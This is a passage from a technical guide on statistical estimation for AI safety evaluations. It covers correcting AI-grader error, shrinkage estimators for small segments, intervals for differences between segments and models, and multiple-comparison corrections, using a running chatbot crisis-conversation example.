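Here *g* is the grader's score and *y* is the human label. Suppose the logs contain 10,000 crisis conversations and the grader flags 8% of them. Humans label a random sample of 400 and find 7% unsafe, while the grader flagged 9% of the same 400. The grader's rate was two percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimated unsafe rate for all 10,000 is 8% − 2%, or 6%.

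The formula applies the whole difference, however poor the grader is. The generalized regression estimator, which survey statisticians used long before AI evaluation, adds a slope *λ* that controls how much the grader's scores count:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{GREG}} = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{all}} - \bar g_{\text{sample}})$$

A slope of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a slope of 0 gives the human average alone. The evaluator estimates the slope by regressing the human labels on the grader's scores, so a useless grader gets a slope near 0. With a slope of 0.5, the estimate in the example would be 7% − 0.5%, or 6.5%.

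Kawano and colleagues show why tuning matters. They estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a 10% sample, or about 27 answers per type. As predictions, they used another model's record of right and wrong answers on the same questions, which correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.31). Without predictions, the typical error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. Untuned prediction-powered inference raised it to 0.106, while the tuned form, with a slope of about a third, lowered it slightly to 0.080. With a stronger predictor (correlation 0.61), both forms lowered the error to 0.074.

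Tuning keeps a weak grader from making the estimates worse, but it can't make the grader informative. On the PRISM ratings, an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.40 with users' own ratings, and the tuned estimator reduced the typical error only from 2.51 to 2.42 points on the 100-point scale. Adding features such as response length reduced it to 2.15.

The crisis segment shows the same pattern. The next table gives approximate margins for 400 random human labels when the grader has scored all crisis traffic. Each column is consistent with a measured rate of 8% and a sensitivity of 0.90.

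| Method | *f* = 2%, true rate 6.8% | *f* = 6%, true rate 2.4% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Tuned form | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |

With the better grader, every method improves on human labels alone. With the worse one, only the tuned form does, and not by much.

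### Reusing error rates from elsewhere

The main advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the human-labeled replies don't need the same failure rate as the traffic. An evaluator could use an existing set in which half the replies are unsafe. Lee and colleagues show that when the failure rates differ, prediction-powered inference becomes biased, but Rogan-Gladen remains valid if the grader has the same sensitivity and false positive rate on the labeled replies as on the traffic.

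A grader's error rates often differ between the groups being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI graders to compare two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions, and measured grader quality with Youden's index (sensitivity minus the false positive rate). In biology, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, and the interval for the difference was well below zero.

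Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval still missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that when a grader is this poor, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula.

Error rates can also differ within a segment. Dobi and colleagues note that high-risk content may be harder to grade, so test items chosen for convenience can misstate the error rates that matter. They estimate both rates from a random part of the daily sample and apply the sampling weights. For crisis conversations, that means checking the grader on replies drawn from crisis traffic and weighting the replies if some were more likely to be selected than others.

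### Dividing human labels among segments

Human labels drawn in proportion to traffic can't provide these estimates for every segment. Of 300 such labels in the running example, about 285 would come from general chat, 12 from health advice and 3 from crisis conversations. The evaluator could check the grader reasonably well on general chat but would learn almost nothing about its errors in crisis conversations. The evaluator therefore needs to set the number of human labels separately for each segment, as with the number of conversations.

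The Rogan-Gladen variance gives a rough size for that budget. If the false positive rate in the crisis segment is 2%, humans would have to check about 840 safe replies to keep uncertainty about that rate from adding more than one point to the margin. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels between safe and unsafe replies, which starts with a small pilot to estimate the error rates. For this grader, the rule gives about five safe replies for each unsafe one.

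The evaluator knows which replies the grader flagged before humans label any, so the grader's label can serve as the risk flag in a stratified sample. This is often the most efficient choice. For the grader with a false positive rate of 2%, Neyman allocation would assign about 120 of the 400 human labels to flagged crisis replies and 280 to unflagged ones. The evaluator then uses only the human labels, weighting each group by its share of crisis traffic. The margin would be about 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the tuned estimator on a simple random sample. For the worse grader, it would be about 0.8 points instead of 1.3.

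The stratified sample may still contain none of the failures that the grader missed. With the worse grader, this would happen in more than half of such samples, so the evaluator should calculate an exact upper limit for the unflagged replies.

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. At Pinterest, using the majority of three human reviews instead of a single review improved a combined measure of precision and sensitivity against expert labels by about three points. For clinical or culturally specific segments, a few labels from qualified reviewers may therefore be more useful than many from people who make the same mistakes as the grader.

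Pinterest doesn't correct every figure it publishes internally. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or once grader bias is as large as the changes the evaluator wants to detect. The crisis segment crosses the first threshold at a false positive rate of 0.8%. Whichever method an evaluator uses, Fiedler recommends reporting whether the figure is corrected, how many human labels the correction used and where they came from, the grader's error rates with their intervals, and which sources of uncertainty the final interval includes.

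## Borrowing information from other segments

The methods so far produce direct estimates, which use outcome labels from one segment alone. If a segment has only 50 graded conversations, its direct estimate has a wide margin of error. A shrinkage estimate narrows the margin by pulling the direct estimate towards the rate predicted by other segments or a statistical model. This introduces bias if the segment's true rate differs from the prediction, but it often reduces the variance enough to bring the result closer to the truth.

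Survey statisticians call this field small area estimation, because it began with surveys that had many respondents overall but few in each district. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published its standard model, which they developed to estimate incomes in small places.

### The Fay-Herriot weight

The Fay-Herriot model has two layers. In the first, the segments' true rates *θ* vary around a predicted rate *μ* with variance *σ*², the between-segment variance. In the second, each segment's direct estimate *z* varies around its true rate with sampling variance *d*. The simplest version uses the same *μ* for every segment, while others use a regression to predict *μ* from the segment's characteristics.

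A shrinkage estimate gives the direct estimate a weight *γ* and the prediction the remaining 1 − *γ*. Its error is

$$\gamma z + (1-\gamma)\mu - \theta = \gamma(z-\theta) + (1-\gamma)(\mu-\theta)$$

The first term is sampling error and the second is the bias from using the prediction. The two are independent under the model, so the mean squared error is *γ*²*d* + (1 − *γ*)²*σ*². Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

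$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d}$$

With this weight, the mean squared error is *γd*, compared with *d* for the direct estimate. The weight is close to 1 if the segment has many labels or if segments differ greatly, and close to 0 if the segment has few labels and the others are similar.

Suppose an evaluator finds 6 unsafe replies in 50 conversations from one segment. The direct estimate is 12%, with a standard error of 4.6 points and a margin of error of 9.0 points. Other segments average 4%, and the between-segment standard deviation is 2 points. The weight on the direct estimate is 4 / (4 + 21.1), or 0.16, so the shrinkage estimate is 4% + 0.16 × 8 points, or 5.3%. Its margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of 0.16 × 21.1, or about 3.6 points.

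The result depends heavily on the between-segment standard deviation. If it were 4 points instead of 2, the estimate would be 7.4% with a margin of 5.9 points. If it were 1 point, the estimate would be 4.4% with a margin of 1.9 points.

The evaluator usually has to estimate the between-segment variance from the same data. Direct estimates differ from the predicted rates partly because the segments differ and partly because of sampling error. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) average the squared differences, subtract the average sampling variance, and replace a negative result with zero. If the squared differences averaged 25 and the sampling variances 21, the between-segment variance would be 4. If the result were zero, every segment would get its predicted rate, whatever its own labels showed. The calculation is unreliable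 with only a few segments, so it shouldn't be used for the three in the running example.

The sampling variance also needs care, because the usual formula for a proportion gives a larger variance as the observed rate rises toward 50%. The segment's own result would get a weight of 0.51 with 1 unsafe reply in 50, but 0.16 with 6 in 50. The estimate for a segment that looks dangerous would therefore shrink more than the estimate for one that looks safe. With no unsafe replies, the estimated variance is zero, so the segment would keep its 0% with no margin of error.

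One remedy is to assume the same variance per conversation in every segment. With the variance for a 4% rate, the estimate would be 6.7% for 6 in 50 and 2.6% for 0 in 50. But this assumption is poor when failure rates differ widely, as they do in the running example. Kawano and colleagues mention another approach, by Gao and Wakefield, that smooths proportions on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds).

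### When the segment really is worse

The shrinkage interval in the example runs from 1.7% to 8.9%, so it would miss a true unsafe rate of 12%. At that rate, the shrinkage estimate would average about 5.3% over repeated samples of 50 replies. With the sampling variance held at the value above, the interval would reach 12% only if a sample contained at least 16 unsafe replies, which has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance.

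Labeling more conversations corrects this slowly. The nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate about 5% of the time with 200 conversations and about 56% of the time with 1,000.

The interval is narrow because such a segment is almost impossible under the model. A rate of 12% is four between-segment standard deviations above the average, and only about 1 segment in 30,000 would be that high in a normal distribution. An outlier check may not reveal the mistake either. Under the model, the difference between the direct estimate and the prediction has a standard deviation of √(4 + 21.1), or 5.0 points, so the observed difference of 8 points is not unusual. The segment would need about 84 conversations, at an observed rate of 12%, for the difference to exceed 1.96 standard deviations.

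Herlihy and colleagues' shrinkage method had the same effect on real results. Applied to the speech-recognition data from Koenecke and colleagues, it systematically moved the word error rates of the two most extreme groups, Black men and white women, towards the mean. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) warn in *SureMap* that this kind of estimate is biased towards finding less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is.

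### Structured regression, empirical Bayes and SureMap

Three recent methods for AI evaluation use the same tradeoff but make different assumptions about how segments resemble each other.

Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, predicts each group's result from its attributes. For the diabetes data described earlier, the model has terms for each age band, race and gender, plus one for each of the 32 combinations. It also includes averages of clinical measures such as previous hospital visits. The method chooses coefficients that minimize

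$$\sum_g \frac{\bigl(z_g-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j x_{gj}\bigr)^2}{d_g}+\lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Here *z<sub>g</sub>* is the direct estimate for group *g*, *d<sub>g</sub>* is its sampling variance, *x<sub>gj</sub>* is the group's value for characteristic *j*, and the *β* values are the coefficients. The last term penalizes large coefficients. Without the penalty (*λ* = 0), the terms for each combination let the model reproduce the direct estimates exactly. A very large penalty gives every group the same estimate. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting, is used to choose a value of *λ* in between. The method works best if a few attributes explain most of the differences.

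The empirical Bayes method of Fogliato and colleagues uses the Fay-Herriot weight, but the prediction can come from any regression method. They used boosted decision trees, with features that included the model being tested, its confidence in its answers, and numerical representations of the question text. The trees don't have to predict well, because a poor fit increases the estimated between-segment variance, which moves the estimates towards the direct ones.

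SureMap instead treats a group's rate as a sum of random effects. For groups defined by sex and age, the model is

$$\mu_g = \theta_g + \tau_0\zeta + \tau_{\text{sex}}\zeta_{\text{sex}(g)} + \tau_{\text{age}}\zeta_{\text{age}(g)} + \tau_{\text{both}}\zeta_g$$

Each *ζ* is a draw from a standard normal distribution. All groups share the first, groups of the same sex share the second, groups of the same age share the third, and each group has its own value for the last. The *τ* values set the scale of each effect, and *θ<sub>g</sub>* is a starting value, set to zero when the evaluator has only one dataset. SureMap sets the *τ* values by minimizing Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error without setting any data aside. The method assumes that sampling errors are approximately normal and that the variance per observation is the same in every group.

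SureMap can also use results from other organizations that have tested the same AI model. Those organizations need to share only their group averages, sample sizes and an estimate of the variance, not their conversations.

| Method | Main tests | Effect on error | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured regression | Six measures of a hospital readmission model, in 32 patient groups | Much smaller than for direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer | Average coverage close to the stated level, and up to 20% narrower |
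| Empirical Bayes | Four language models on 12 multiple-choice datasets | Mean squared error 30% lower on average than for direct estimates | Average coverage above 90% on most datasets, and 20% narrower on average |
| SureMap | Hospital, census and speech-recognition data | Smaller than for the other methods on hospital and census data, similar to an older shrinkage method on speech | Main results measure errors, not coverage |

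The gains were largest where labels were scarce. When Fogliato and colleagues gave every subgroup 10 labels, empirical Bayes reduced the mean squared error by 19% on the median dataset, compared with 14% when they gave each 50. The regression prediction alone was 10% better than the direct estimate with 10 labels but 52% worse with 50, because its bias remained while the direct estimate improved.

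Borrowing didn't always help. Most groups were large in the text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and empirical Bayes had a higher mean squared error there (0.0016) than direct estimates (0.0010). On two tabular datasets with fewer than ten subgroups, regression alone did better than empirical Bayes. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that having so few groups may have led to poor estimates of the prediction and the between-group variance.

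For SureMap, Khodak and colleagues drew small samples from US census data and estimated an income classifier's error rate in each of 50 states and territories. Compared with direct estimates, sharing results across the states and territories roughly halved the typical error and improved the estimates for all but two of them. Even one additional dataset helped. An AI company could use group averages from several business customers in the same way, as long as the customers define the groups the same way.

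Herlihy and colleagues found that structured regression, empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage method had similar errors on the hospital data. Structured regression tended to be best in small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in large ones. So the quality of the information about each segment may matter more than the choice between these methods.

The sampling variance must also account for clustering. The speech data contained 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's recordings before the analysis, the intervals widened substantially and the estimates shrank more. An evaluator who treats repeated conversations from one user as independent would therefore shrink the estimates too little and report margins of error that are too narrow.

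### Seven estimators on data with known answers

Kawano and colleagues tested their methods on two datasets in which they knew every outcome. The first came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of language models. It contained 9,324 questions from five benchmarks, all answered by Microsoft's phi-4. The questions covered the 34 task types mentioned earlier. The researchers randomly drew 10% of the questions from each task type and repeated this 100 times.

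They compared three direct estimators with four that added shrinkage. Two of the four started from plain averages, and two from the tuned form of prediction-powered inference. In each pair, one estimator pulled the estimates for task types towards a common regression prediction, and the other also pooled information across task types from the same benchmark. Kawano and colleagues use the term "prediction-powered smoothing" for the methods that start from tuned estimates.

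The three sets of predictions came from past results on the same questions. Two sets used the right and wrong answers of earlier models, one a mathematics specialist and the other a small generalist. The third used historical difficulty, based on the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The next table gives the typical error in phi-4's estimated accuracy, in percentage points. Its coverage column gives the range across the three predictors.

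| Estimator | Specialist | Generalist | Difficulty | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 93.5% |
| Untuned prediction-powered | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 93.7–94.3% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 94.1–94.2% |
| Plain average with shrinkage | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 94.0–94.2% |
| Plain average with shrinkage and benchmark groups | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 93.4–94.6% |
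| Tuned with shrinkage | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 94.3–94.5% |
| Tuned with shrinkage and benchmark groups | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 93.6–94.2% |

The last estimator had the smallest error with every predictor. With historical difficulty as the predictor, it was almost as accurate as plain averages from twice as many questions (20% of the total), which had a typical error of 5.6 points.

Pooling alone, which pulled plain averages towards one common mean without any predictor, reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. This may be because the Fay-Herriot weight stays close to 1 when segments differ widely, so the averages shrink little. With historical difficulty as a predictor, the error fell to 7.2 points when starting from the tuned estimates, to 6.1 when adding each task type's average difficulty to the regression, and to 5.9 when grouping by benchmark.

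A predictor's accuracy on individual questions didn't show how useful it would be for whole segments. The specialist's and the generalist's answers had nearly the same correlation with phi-4's results, but the generalist's averages improved the regression much more. The specialist was good at mathematics and poor at following instructions, so its averages were misleading for some task types. Two graders with equal accuracy on individual replies could also differ in how useful they are for whole segments.

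The second dataset, PRISM, had 63 segments, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. A 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per segment, drawn at random within each segment, unlike the deliberately biased samples described earlier. The AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with individual ratings, but the correlation was 0.93 when both were averaged by segment. The next table gives errors on the 100-point rating scale.

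| Estimator | Predictors | Typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Plain average | None | 2.51 | 95.0% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | Judge | 2.42 | 95.0% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | Judge and response features | 2.15 | 94.9% |
| Tuned with shrinkage | Judge | 2.25 | 94.5% |
| Tuned with shrinkage | Judge and response features | 1.53 | 94.3% |
| Tuned with shrinkage and model groups | Judge | 1.94 | 96.4% |
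| Tuned with shrinkage and model groups | Judge and response features | 1.72 | 96.4% |

Grouping segments by language model helped when the judge was the only predictor, but increased the error once the response features were included.

Shrinkage narrowed the intervals most where the plain averages were least precise. In one sample, the average interval in the least precise quarter of segments was 15 points wide for plain averages, 12 for tuned prediction-powered inference with all predictors, and 7 for the best shrinkage estimator. These segments also had the lowest satisfaction, so the estimates for the least satisfied users relied most on data from other segments.

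The improvement from response features may be hard to reproduce in safety work. One of those features was whether the user had chosen the response over the alternatives, which is close to a rating itself. Most chat logs have no equivalent signal for unsafe replies.

Rare failures would also be a harder test. Kawano and colleagues excluded one benchmark task type that phi-4 always answered correctly. In each repetition, they also left out of the results any task type whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, an average of 0.6 of the 34. In a safety evaluation with a 1% failure rate, about three-quarters of samples of 27 conversations would contain no failures.

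### Choosing an estimator by cross-validation

Evaluators usually don't know the true rates, so they can't calculate the errors in these tables. Comparing variances isn't enough, because a shrinkage estimate can have a small variance and a large bias. Kawano and colleagues developed a cross-validation score that estimates total error from the sample alone.

The evaluator randomly divides each segment's labels into equal parts, five in the PRISM study. They fit each candidate estimator to four parts and square the difference between its estimate and the plain average of the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, then average the squared differences.

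This naive score is much too large because the plain average of a fifth of the labels is itself noisy. In the earlier example of 50 conversations, each part would contain 10, and its average would have a sampling variance of about 106 squared points, compared with 21 for the whole sample. A first correction, from Dong and Li, removes the noise that comes from dividing the sample by subtracting the observed variance between the five plain averages and adjusting for their covariance with the candidate's estimates.

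A second bias remains because all five parts come from the same sample. If the sample contains too many failures by chance, the parts do too on average, so the score favors estimators that follow the sample closely. Kawano and colleagues correct for this with

$$S_{\text{debiased}} = S_{\text{adjusted}} - d + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta_{\text{plain}},\hat\theta_{\text{candidate}})$$

where *d* is the variance of the plain average. For the plain average itself, the covariance equals *d*, so the correction adds *d* to the score. For a Fay-Herriot estimate based on plain averages, the covariance is about *γd*. In the example, the correction would add 21 squared points to the plain average's score and subtract about 14 from the shrinkage estimate's score.

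In the PRISM sample that Kawano and colleagues used as an illustration, the score ranked all seven estimators in the same order as their true errors. The next table compares the score with other validation methods over 100 samples with the same total number of labels.

| Validation method | True error of the chosen estimator | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
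| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Half the labels held out | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| A fifth of the labels held out | 1.68 | 3.54 |

Using the debiased score to choose an estimator worked no better than using naive cross-validation, but it was the only method that gave a realistic estimate of the error. That estimate can still be far off in a single sample. In the illustration, the estimated error of the chosen estimator was 1.09, while the actual average was 1.53.

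The score can't show that an estimate is right for a particular segment. Kawano and colleagues weighted the PRISM segments by traffic share, so a crisis segment with 1% of traffic would contribute only 1% of the total. Weighting all 63 segments equally would raise that only to about 1.6%. An evaluator can examine the segment's own score, but it would be noisy because it rests on the same few labels.

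### Average coverage and coverage in an unusual segment

The coverage figures in these studies are averages across segments. If 95 ordinary segments had intervals that always contained the true rate and five dangerous segments had intervals that never did, average coverage would still be 95%.

The Fay-Herriot model produces a milder version of this pattern even when all its assumptions are correct. Suppose a segment's true rate is *k* between-segment standard deviations above the prediction. Measured in units of the shrinkage estimate's own standard error, its bias is *k*√(1 − *γ*) and its sampling standard deviation is √*γ*. The coverage of the 95% interval is therefore

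$$P\left(\left|\sqrt{\gamma}\,Z-k\sqrt{1-\gamma}\right|<1.96\right)$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. Across all segments, *k* also follows a standard normal distribution, so the total variance is *γ* + (1 − *γ*), or 1, and average coverage is 95%. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, with a weight of 0.16 and a prediction of 4%.

| True unsafe rate | Standard deviations above the prediction | Coverage of the shrinkage interval |
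|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 6% | 1 | 99.6% |
| 8% | 2 | 62% |
| 10% | 3 | 2% |
| 12% | 4 | close to 0% |

Intervals that borrow information from other segments contain the true value too often in typical segments and not often enough in unusual ones, and these errors offset each other in the average coverage. The coverage of a valid direct interval, which uses only the segment's own data, doesn't depend on how the segment compares with others.

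More robust shrinkage intervals only partly solve this. Fogliato and colleagues used intervals by Armstrong and colleagues, which remain valid when the differences between segments don't follow a normal distribution. But these intervals guarantee coverage only on average across segments, which Fogliato and colleagues warn against overlooking when testing hypotheses about subgroups. They add that an evaluator interested in only some of the subgroups shouldn't choose a method for its average error across all of them.

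Safety evaluators often need a reliable result for the segment that least resembles the others, such as a language in which a safety filter doesn't work. Someone estimating average performance across 63 product categories, by contrast, may accept a large error in one category in exchange for smaller errors in the rest.

### Using a shrinkage estimate in a safety evaluation

An evaluator should publish the direct estimate and its interval beside the shrinkage estimate, so that readers can see how far shrinkage moved the estimate. In the example, the direct estimate is 12% (Wilson interval 5.6% to 23.8%) and the shrinkage estimate is 5.3% (interval 1.7% to 8.9%).

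The evaluator should also report what the model pulls the segment estimates towards, which predictors it uses, how many segments it includes, the estimated between-segment standard deviation, and how it calculates sampling variances. The weight on the segment's own labels is particularly informative, since a weight of 16%, for example, means that the prediction supplies the other 84% of the estimate.

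If the model fits poorly, evaluators should report only the direct estimate. For an earlier method that models the distribution of a classifier's scores, *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) recommends checking the model's predictions on held-out data against a simple estimate made separately for each group, and returning to the direct estimates if no model passes. In tests by Herlihy and colleagues, that method had the narrowest intervals, but their coverage was well below the stated level.

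Evaluators shouldn't pass a segment based on shrinkage alone. If the highest acceptable unsafe rate were 10%, the segment in the example would pass on its shrinkage interval but not on its direct interval. When the two disagree like this, the evaluator should grade more conversations from the segment. At an unsafe rate near 12%, about 450 graded conversations would give the direct estimate a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

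Kawano and colleagues note that a smoothing model can use a segment's characteristics to predict its result even when the segment has no labels, but that it is still an open question when such predictions are reliable. An evaluator should label any such figure as a prediction and not count the segment as tested.

However, shrinkage can justify further testing of a segment that looks safe. Suppose a segment has no unsafe replies in 25 conversations, but similar segments average 8% with a between-segment standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The shrinkage estimate, calculated with the sampling variance for an 8% rate, would be about 7%. If the segment is safer than similar segments, this estimate is too high, but acting on it only means some extra grading.

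## Comparing segments and naming the worst one

In the running example, 8% of crisis replies and 3% of health replies were unsafe. To claim that the chatbot handles crises worse than health questions, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between the two rates.

### An interval for a difference

The evaluator drew the two samples independently, so their variances add:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$$

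The standard errors are 0.86 points for crisis conversations and 0.54 for health advice, so the standard error of the difference is 1.01. The difference is 5 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 7.0. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the grader could account for part of it if it makes more false alarms in crisis conversations.

Two segments' intervals can overlap even when their rates differ, so the common shortcut of checking for overlap can miss a real difference. Suppose the evaluator also graded 1,000 conversations about legal advice and found 50 unsafe replies. The interval for legal advice, 3.6% to 6.4%, overlaps the one for health advice, 1.9% to 4.1%. Yet the difference is 2.0 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7, which excludes zero. When two intervals have the same margin, they stop overlapping only once the estimates are two margins apart,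 but the interval for the difference excludes zero once the estimates are more than about 1.41 margins apart.

For small segments, Newcombe's hybrid score method builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. If these run from *ℓ*₁ to *u*₁ and from *ℓ*₂ to *u*₂, the limits for the difference are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L &= \hat p_1-\hat p_2-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-\ell_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}\\
U &= \hat p_1-\hat p_2+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-\ell_2)^2}
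\end{aligned}
$$

If one segment has 2 failures in 30 conversations and another has 0 in 25, the difference is 6.7 percentage points, with an interval from −7.5 to 21.3. The simple formula gives a narrower interval, from −2.3 to 15.6, because it treats the 0% as exact.

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, used Newcombe's method on a model that predicts which students will drop out of a course. They prefer intervals to p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference) because readers often take a non-significant p-value as proof that no gap exists. To argue that two segments are practically equal, an evaluator needs the whole interval to lie within a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points either way. With 1,000 conversations per segment and unsafe rates near 3%, the margin of error on the difference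 is 1.5 points, so the observed difference must be under half a point.

### Comparing a segment with the total

Evaluators often compare a segment with the overall rate. The two estimates share data, so adding their variances is wrong. If the segment has traffic share *W* and the evaluator sampled each segment separately, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_s-\hat p_{st})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_s)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{st})-2W\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_s)$$

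The last term, the covariance, hardly affects the margin for crisis conversations, which are 1% of traffic, but it greatly reduces the margin for general chat. The unsafe rate in general chat is 0.15 points below the overall rate. Without the covariance, the margin on that difference would be 0.85 points, and the difference would look like noise. The correct margin is 0.05 points, because general chat makes up most of the total and errors in its rate move both rates together.

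Comparing a segment with everything outside it is usually clearer than comparing it with the total. The difference from the total is 1 − *W* times the difference from the rest, where *W* is the segment's share of the total, so the two comparisons lead to the same conclusion. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with everyone else. The *meval* toolbox instead compares a segment such as women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25, which leaves out older women and young men.

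### Two models on the same prompts

When an evaluator runs two models on the same prompts, some prompts are difficult for both, so the two sets of outcomes are correlated. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each prompt, which gives

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}$$

where *s* is a model's score on a prompt. If the standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, which doesn't follow from his formula.)

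Suppose the evaluator runs a new model on the 1,000 crisis prompts, and unsafe replies fall from 80 to 60. Both models fail on 45 prompts, only the old one fails on 35, and only the new one fails on 15, so their failures have a correlation of 0.62. The improvement is 2 percentage points, with a paired interval from 0.6 to 3.4. If the evaluator treated the samples as independent, the interval would be −0.2 to 4.2, and they might wrongly conclude that the data could not distinguish the models.

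Only the 50 prompts on which the models disagree give evidence about which model is safer. McNemar's test uses only these discordant pairs and computes the probability that a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly. With fewer than six pairs, the result can't reach the 5% significance level even if one model is safer on all of them. If the models disagree on 5% of prompts, a segment needs about 120 prompts to produce six disagreements on average.

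*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unequal treatment, used this kind of calculation to set its sample sizes. With nine discordant pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an asymmetry only if the true split is about 91 to 9. Having the same chance of detecting a 75 to 25 split requires about 30 discordant pairs. The protocol therefore tests hypotheses only on results pooled across topics. For single topics, with 30 to 40 pairs each, it reports intervals without a test, and its software labels any result from fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

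Pairing can also help compare segments. If an evaluator translates the same prompts into two languages, the paired formula applies to the difference in results between the languages.

### Changes in behaviour and changes in mix

Two releases of a system usually serve different traffic. In the next table, a new release has a lower unsafe rate in every segment, but the overall rate rises because more people use it for health questions and during crises.

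| Segment | Old share | New share | Old unsafe rate | New unsafe rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General chat | 95% | 90% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Health advice | 4% | 7% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Crisis conversations | 1% | 3% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| All traffic | 100% | 100% | 1.15% | 1.21% |

The evaluator can split the change into two parts, using the average of the old and new values for whatever each part holds constant:

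$$\Delta=\sum_h \bar W_h\,(p_h^{\text{new}}-p_h^{\text{old}})+\sum_h (W_h^{\text{new}}-W_h^{\text{old}})\,\bar p_h$$

The first sum is the change in behaviour, −0.13 points, and the second is the change in mix, +0.19 points.

The two parts can have very different margins. If the rates came from 1,000 conversations per segment in each release and the shares were exact counts, the margin would be about 0.8 points for the behaviour part and 0.04 points for the mix part. The evaluator could be confident that the new mix raised the unsafe rate, but not that the model had improved.

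This calculation doesn't account for changes in the mix of prompts within a segment, such as a larger share of the most severe crises. Running both releases on the same logged prompts removes this problem and allows a paired comparison.

Differences in the mix of cases can also distort a comparison between groups of users. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's test of its own system for deciding whether a medical treatment qualifies for approval in advance. Some medical guidelines produce more errors than others, and patient groups differ in which guidelines apply to them. The company fitted a regression with a separate term for each guideline, then used it to estimate what each group's error rate would be if all groups had the same mix of guidelines. The adjusted difference between groups helps show whether the system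 treats similar cases differently. A safety report also needs the unadjusted difference, even if harder cases explain all of it, because it describes what each group experiences.

### Forty segments at once

With 40 independent segments and exact 95% intervals, the chance that all 40 intervals contain their true values is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 13%. The chance that at least one doesn't is therefore 87%, and on average two won't.

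*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports ten runs on simulated data, each including ten groups that the model treated no differently from the reference group. In six runs, at least one of those groups still showed a statistically significant gap.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the comparisons. For 40 segments, each interval has a 99.875% confidence level, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.23, which makes every margin about 65% wider. *meval* uses Holm's version, which tests the smallest p-value against 5%/40, the next against 5%/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Comparing each segment with a single reference group keeps the number of tests at 40, rather than the 780 needed to compare every pair.

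An evaluator needs the correction for a claim about all segments, such as "no segment exceeds 10%", or about a segment picked after seeing the results. Someone who cares only about Portuguese can use the ordinary interval for Portuguese, however many other languages the evaluator tested. The running example has only three pairs to compare, and the corrected interval for the difference between crisis conversations and health advice is 2.6 to 7.4 points. The gap between crisis conversations and general chat is larger, so the evaluator can safely name crisis conversations as the worst segment.

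### Why the worst segment looks worse than it is

Suppose 40 segments have 100 graded conversations each, and every segment has a true failure rate of 5%. The highest observed rate will average about 10% and the lowest about 1%, so a report would show a gap of about nine points between segments that don't differ.

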